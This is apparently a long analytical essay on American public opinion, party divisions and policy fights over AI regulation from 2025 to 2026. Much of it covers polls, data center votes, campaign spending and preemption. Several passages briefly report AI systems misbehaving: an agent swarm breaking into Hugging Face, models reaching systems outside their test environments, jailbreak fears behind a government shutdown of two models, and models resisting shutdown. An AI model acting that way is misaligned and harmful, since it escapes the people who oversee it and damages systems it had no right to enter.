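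Polls conflict on how views of AI's pace differ by age. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll. In YouGov's May poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to think the pace about right, by 28 percent to 18 percent. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. Republicans were the most trusting political group.

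These age figures don't show whether young Republicans disagree with older ones, because they cover all adults and young adults lean Democratic. Religion is even harder to assess. Pew's table on the AI race with China, for example, breaks answers down by sex, age, education and party, but not by church attendance or attachment to Trump. Such polls can't show whether ordinary Republicans divide into the camps Nicastro describes.

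Events for activists are weak evidence of what conservative voters want. According to the headline of Smith's account, AI lost the September debate between Joe Allen and Joe Lonsdale. Smith describes the audience as a "hard-right crowd" at a policy forum in Dallas. However anyone judged the winner, that audience was not a representative sample of conservative voters.

### Who should write the rules

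In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65 percent of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats, 72 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

Republicans agree more strongly when a question is about keeping rules. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. Only 9 percent of all adults chose faster development. This is useful evidence because the question included a tradeoff. But Gallup did not specify the rules, and few people will say they want less data security.

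Two polls asked about checks on AI models before their release. Both came from advocacy groups that favor stricter oversight.

- The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a "formal review process" before companies release models widely. The Star-Telegram reported that 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported it. Trump had just signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily, so most Republicans wanted more than he had asked for.
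- ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked about 750 Republican voters in May how the government should approach risky AI. Half preferred a safety review like the one the FDA gives new medicines, and 41 percent said the government must approve AI systems before their release. The only other choice was "neither," which 9 percent picked.

The second question probably exaggerates support for prior approval, because voters who wanted lighter rules had no answer that fit. In the same survey, 85 percent supported independent audits of advanced AI companies, again in response to a question that mentioned national security risks. But people on the other side of the dispute have read Republican opinion similarly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a techno-optimist and the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican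 voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

Conti's fourth premise is that conservatives distrust regulators. The Next Web (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent felt the same about companies using it responsibly. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Republicans, once the more skeptical party, are now less skeptical of government regulation than Democrats. The most likely reason is that Trump now runs the government. If so, many Republican voters distrust regulators appointed by the other party more than they distrust regulation itself, and that distrust is a weaker basis for a permanent ban than Conti supposes.

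Voters have no clear preference between state and federal rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The question did not mention preemption, so the answers don't measure how many people would object if Congress overrode their state's law.

Republicans differ most from Democrats over China. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). So did 56 percent of people 65 and older, but only 26 percent of those under 30. Many people may be wrong about which country is ahead, however. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United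 States was. Even among Republicans, 30 percent thought China was ahead and 17 percent thought the United States was. People who believe China is ahead have a stronger motive to oppose a slowdown than the American lead in computing power would justify.

### Whether voters follow Trump

Voters often support a policy because their party's leader does. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in 2017. They told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, on subjects such as the minimum wage and gun background checks. Many moved toward the position they were told was his. Those who called themselves strong Republicans or conservatives were among the most likely to do so.

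None of the AI polls described here told a random subset of respondents where Trump stood, so the evidence on whether voters follow him on AI is indirect. The ten-point fall among Republicans in YouGov's polls between May and July is consistent with voters following him, but it could also be partly chance. In late September, the month he dismissed AI risk as a hoax, more than half of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Only 31 percent of all adults approved of his handling of AI. About half of Republicans thought their party would handle it better than the Democrats, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party.

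AI also seems less tied to party than most issues. In a survey reported by the Miami Herald, Annenberg asked people to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. On AI regulation, 22 percent of each party thought she would have done about the same as he had. Opinions that party loyalty has not yet fixed could change quickly if Republican leaders agreed on a message.

Trump has clearly supported data centers, but he has not persuaded most of his party. In August he wrote that a community would only not want them if it wished to be "backwards and poor." CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in November that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new one in their area. Voters may need less guidance from a leader to form a view on a building near their home than on the chance of losing control of superintelligence.

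### Why "too fast" does not mean "stop"

A person who says AI is moving too fast could want a ban, a pause, an audit, or better schools and retraining, and the question doesn't distinguish between these. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but most also wanted the government to prioritize economic growth, and about half wanted it to promote innovation. Those goals are easier to combine with regulated development than with a ban. In Pew's February survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots. Annenberg found that 57 percent expected AI to help medical research.

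Support can also fall when a question mentions a drawback. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data center nearby. Support dropped to 23 percent if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent at $50. Support for banning chatbots might drop similarly if the question reminded people that they would lose the one they use at work. When Gallup and Fox mentioned slower development or competition with China, however, about 80 percent still chose rules or a careful approach. Voters seem willing to accept slower development for the sake of caution, but Gallup and Fox did not ask in these questions whether they would give up AI.

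There is little direct evidence of what voters think about superintelligence, and AP-NORC didn't ask about banning it. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent of adults said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. That answer covers both a conditional pause and a permanent ban, so Miller and a cautious engineer who expects to have a safe design in five years could both have chosen it.

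### Data centers on the ballot

In November 2026, people in ten states voted directly on data centers in 41 local contests, and the side opposed to data centers won all but one (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

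Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Piqua, Urbana and several other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

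Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. These areas were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already worried about a project. But national opinion had also turned against data centers. In the Politico poll from early 2026, supporters of a local data center had outnumbered opponents, who made up 28 percent. Another poll, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, found Republicans more supportive than Democrats. By May, Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed. Annenberg found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor, with opposition lower than in Gallup's poll perhaps only because its question made it easier to give no opinion.

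The local bans are literally suppression, but they restrict data centers rather than AI itself. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, cites Politico's judgment that the election was unlikely to halt data centers but could make them more expensive.

Voters mostly complained about electricity, water and the environment, which are not Conti's reasons. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard something closer to Conti's complaint in focus groups, where participants called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works." When moderators explained that data centers support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

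### What the campaign money bought

Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, spent $72.3 million on AI by Gage's count. Groups allied with the Tech Right spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stronger safety rules or less power for AI companies spent the other $44.4 million. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent about $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

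| Network | Main donors | Record in November, by Gage's count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, pro-industry | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First, pro-safety | Anthropic and its staff | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, populist | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

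Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," as quoted in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Public First's record suggests that party mattered more than AI. Its network supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry's Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First.

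The populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Husted, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas all lost despite moving toward restraint. Husted and Marshall had taken up voters' complaints about data centers, and Abbott had become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

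### Did AI decide the election?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Buchanan's firm found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two polls taken shortly before the vote. In one, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue, and in the other, 3 percent named AI as the country's most important problem.

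These numbers are consistent because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living may blame data centers for a higher electricity bill and so call them a major factor too. The CBS exit poll also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but the television networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this may not be separate confirmation.

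In *It Was a Data Center Election After All*, Britschgi (2026) argues that data centers hurt Republicans because Trump was nearly alone among national politicians in praising them. He acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. He suggests that they gained little because their Republican opponents had turned against data centers too. Another possibility is that candidates in harder races were more willing to try the issue. Climate Power, an advocacy group, reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage does not show how many people changed their vote because of the issue.

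Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The CBS results support this for conservatives, because most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted Republican. A few intense voters can matter in a close race, as Hashim and colleagues point out, but many of these races were not close. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and the economy and Trump's unpopularity could explain much of that.

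Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by November 4, or 87 percent, were AI "boosters" in its own ratings. Whether boosters were more likely to lose depends on their share of all House Republicans, which the article does not give. If that share was 80 percent and AI had no effect on the losses, the chance of at least 13 boosters among 15 losers would be about 40 percent. If the share was 60 percent, the chance would be under 3 percent. The 15 were also an early count, and they came from competitive districts, where Republicans may have had different records from colleagues in safe seats. A fairer test would check whether Republican boosters lost more votes than Republican skeptics in similar districts.

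## How Republican and Democratic officials have acted

Newsweek's count of defeated "boosters" comes from its AI Policy Scorecard, which rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster) using votes and public statements. It scores them on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. Newsweek found that the parties' averages were close on everything except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

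Close averages can hide deep divisions within a party. A party split evenly between scores of 1 and 5 averages 3, as does a party whose members all score 3. The Republican average on regulation combines Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory testing of advanced models, with Ted Cruz, who wants to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. A single score can also hide one member's mixed views. Newsweek rated Senator Jon Husted a booster, although he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Because Congress has passed few laws on AI, the ratings must depend heavily on what members say.

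Republican members of Congress differ on data centers from Democrats and from their own voters, most of whom oppose having one nearby. The parties agree most easily about harm to particular people. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI. Cruz wrote it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Trump signed it that May.

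### The fight over state AI laws

Three days after Trump signed that law, the House passed his large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. No Democrat voted for the bill and only two Republicans voted against it, but members were voting on the whole bill, so the vote is poor evidence of their views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

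Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on funding. To get a share of $500 million in new federal money, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a weaker version with him, which would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and she abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

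Senators agreed less than that margin suggests. Once the deal collapsed, the moratorium was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, hoping to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order criticized a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which it said might force models to give false answers. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare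 those protecting children.

The administration has also pressured Republican states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed a Republican's bill requiring AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill did not become law.

The White House sent Congress its proposals, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on March 20. They include recommendations that national security agencies learn to assess frontier models and that small businesses get help adopting AI. Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules, so states can still enforce them unless a court stops them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard is now possible.

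### Why states' rights and child safety divide Republicans

Republicans on both sides of the preemption debate make a conservative argument. Supporters of preemption point out that a company sells the same model in Texas as in California. If California writes the strictest rules, the company may follow them everywhere, leaving Texans under laws made by legislators they cannot vote out. Supporters argue that a national law would prevent this.

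Opponents of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws answer that Republican states have laws of their own to protect. In 2024 Tennessee, home of the country music industry, outlawed using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. States can also try different rules and learn from the results, which should appeal to followers of Hayek.

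Child safety made the moratorium harder to defend because Congress had little to offer in place of the state laws. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, but the House never voted on it. A moratorium would therefore have removed state protections without creating national ones, which was Blackburn's main objection. In March 2026 she released a draft law that would override some state AI laws while setting national rules on child safety and artists' rights. She evidently objected to the lack of a federal replacement more than to preemption itself.

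Gage and Nicastro classify the Alliance for a Better Future differently, but it belongs with the Republicans who share this concern. On its website, the group called itself "pro-family" and "pro-innovation" and said it would fight for AI safeguards, which supports Nicastro's description. The group is skeptical of the industry but wants rules rather than suppression. The similarly named Alliance for the Future is much closer to the industry's position.

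### What seven officials have proposed

The table compares the main proposals of five Republicans, Bernie Sanders, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat in the House. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Official | Target | Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
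| Hawley | AI companions for minors | Ban on offering them to minors, with age checks | Introduced October 2025; not law | Only for minors |
| Hawley | Advanced models | Mandatory federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not law | No |
| Hawley | New data centers | National moratorium | Proposed November 2026 | Yes, of construction |
| Blackburn | Chatbots and AI copies of people's work or likeness | Legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm; national rules replacing some state laws | Draft released March 2026; not law | No |
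| Cruz | Federal rules that hinder AI | Two-year waivers, which companies could renew | Introduced September 2025; not law | No |
| DeSantis | Chatbots used by children; unauthorized use of likenesses | State "bill of rights," including parental controls | Passed by the Florida Senate in 2026 but not the House | No |
| Cox | Mental health chatbots | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; limits on selling user data | Utah law since May 2025 | No |
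| Sanders, with Casar | Superintelligence and advanced AI | Permanent ban on the first; pause on the second until rules exist | Introduced September 2026; not law | Yes |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | New AI data centers | National moratorium until Congress passes safeguards | Introduced March 2026; not law | Yes, of construction |

Only the bill from Sanders and Greg Casar would suppress a kind of AI for everyone. It would create a cabinet-level department to monitor frontier models throughout their development. According to Sanders and Casar, officials would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial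 superintelligence* (2026) that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

None of the seven officials has proposed taking chatbots away from adults, the part of Conti's program that most distinguishes him from Miller. The Republicans come closest to Conti on restrictions for children. Hawley's bill would suppress one product for one group of customers by barring companies from offering AI companions to teenagers, even with their parents' approval. Adults could still use them.

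Unlike most Republicans in Congress, Hawley agrees with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez about stopping data center construction, but his reasons differ from theirs. He has emphasized electricity bills and the danger of losing elections. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would use the moratorium to force Congress to act, keeping it in place until Congress agreed on laws about safety, jobs and the environment. A Republican could support stopping construction because of power prices and still vote against their conditions for restarting it.

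The governors have an advantage over the senators because they can act without waiting for Congress. Cox's law is narrow, but it is the only proposal in the table that is in force. Ron DeSantis failed to persuade the Republican leaders of Florida's House, which shows that control by one party does not guarantee agreement about AI. Term limits require him to leave office in January 2027.

### How the administration halted two models

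Trump began his second term by revoking President Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. His administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In May, several developers agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the agreements also covered tests after release.

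Trump was less sure about putting government testing into an order. He abandoned one version and signed another within weeks, as the headline of O'Brien (2026) indicates: *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. He signed the second version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Mintz's *AI* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The government uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are powerful enough to qualify. According to ML Strategies, the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

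Ten days later, on June 12, the government took the much stronger step of ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was for selected customers, and Fable was a version with more safeguards for general use. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse.

The order relied on export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The ban therefore covered foreigners in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by turning off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned other AI companies that they might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

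In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI faced a milder restriction when the government asked it to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

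For 18 days, the Trump administration suppressed two products more thoroughly than any conservative bill would have. Conti welcomed such moves. But officials had decided only that foreigners should not have the models, not that the models were too dangerous for Americans. The shutdown extended to Americans because Anthropic had difficulty separating the two groups. The case also supports the conservative worry about official discretion. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders could not easily tell how much the June decision was about jailbreaks and how much it was about that dispute.

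The episode also seems to put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. They can legally refuse to show the government their next model, but they now know that officials can shut down a model after release. In August the administration completed the framework for these reviews and went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called the June use of export controls unprecedented.

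The administration became more careful about who else could use the strongest AI models while pushing to use them more itself. A national security memorandum issued four days after the June 2 order directs intelligence agencies and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) is therefore only partly right to interpret the order and the memorandum as a more cautious turn.

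### Amodei, Trump and the Pro-Human Assembly

The dispute became much more public in September 2026. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a call for a slowdown, on September 12, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Amodei's company. Amodei still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he had come to think that developers were improving AI faster than they could make it safe. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

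Sam Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies also supported a slowdown. Support for restraint therefore came from inside the industry as well as outside it, though innovation-first conservatives could still suspect the leading companies of wanting to slow down their rivals.

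PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump first responded to the warnings on Sunday, when he acknowledged some need for regulation, gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. On Monday he went much further, writing that AI destroying humanity was a hoax. He compared the warnings to those about climate change and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He also asked why business leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during an onstage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking over.

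Trump contradicted himself in these posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If AI poses no serious danger, the government had no reason to stop Anthropic. His position makes more sense as a claim about who should decide, as does his remark that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. He accepts officials restricting a model when he thinks it necessary, but rejects rules that would bind him and the companies in advance.

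His allies gave the hoax claim a political explanation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks had attributed AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Organizations that warn about AI do have wealthy donors, as do organizations that oppose regulation.

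On Tuesday, September 15, Steve Bannon and Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organized the event, which also drew religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie," and Bannon said citizens would no longer beg favors from oligarchs. Both agreed that people should control AI and that technology companies had too much power.

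Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" China from the whole American AI industry before making rules at home, by ending chip sales and cutting off access to American technology. These demands are hard to combine because China is unlikely to agree to a joint pause with a country that is trying to cut it off. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that the speakers agreed more on wanting safeguards than on a plan.

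Republican leaders in Congress sided with Trump. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he favored some guardrails but that companies should be responsible for safety. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) quotes the interview, in which he also said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked him to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The House turned instead to the Ratepayer Protection Act, and even that bill failed to become law.

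Conservative writers were less united than these leaders. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, saw a right-wing consensus forming against "AI doomerism" and rejected it because AI agents had already broken into off-limits systems. Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, wrote that he and fellow editor Nicastro disagreed with the magazine's executive director about this. Nicastro complained that the White House now answered every objection by invoking the need to beat China.

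### What the "Trump AI accord" requires

Two weeks after calling AI risk a hoax, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a safety agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, has six corporate signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and release frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks:

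1. Controls during training and use that watch for dangerous abilities, including help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that confirms the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems are fixed.

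The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The accord addresses that problem directly but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. If a company fired its auditor, the other signatories could complain, but no agency could fine it for breaking the accord.

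Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's adoption of industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord is compatible with both views, because its signatories accept that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

Two days after the midterms, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged his party to put "Trump's AI accord" into law so that it could win the issue by 2028 (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). He must mean the September agreement. Such a law would restrain powerful AI without suppressing it. The idea has obvious advantages for Republicans, since Trump has already approved the accord and the largest companies have signed it. But Congress would have to add what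 the accord lacks, including a definition of the companies it covers, standards for auditors and penalties.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress did so, a ban like the one Sanders proposes could seem to prohibit all AI.

### Before the new Congress

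Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any AI law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Investors seem to expect change anyway. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, though investors may have had other reasons to sell. Industry leaders had started preparing for a Democratic Congress by early October, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026).

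In November, Amodei (2026) offered the new majority principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is more specific than his September essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for frontier development in general. The first three overlap with the accord. The speed limit would go much further, because it would forbid developers to use a research method that could give them a large advantage.

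The proposals with the best chance of passing already have support in both parties, and Trump has not attacked them. They include protections for children who use chatbots, rules that make data centers pay for their own power, and a legal version of the accord. Republicans could demand preemption of state laws in return. Democrats might agree if the federal rules were strict enough, but the governors and social conservatives who opposed the 2025 moratorium would want to keep their states' laws on children. Trump would almost certainly veto a national ban on superintelligence or new data centers, and Hawley is so far the only one of the five Republicans to propose either.
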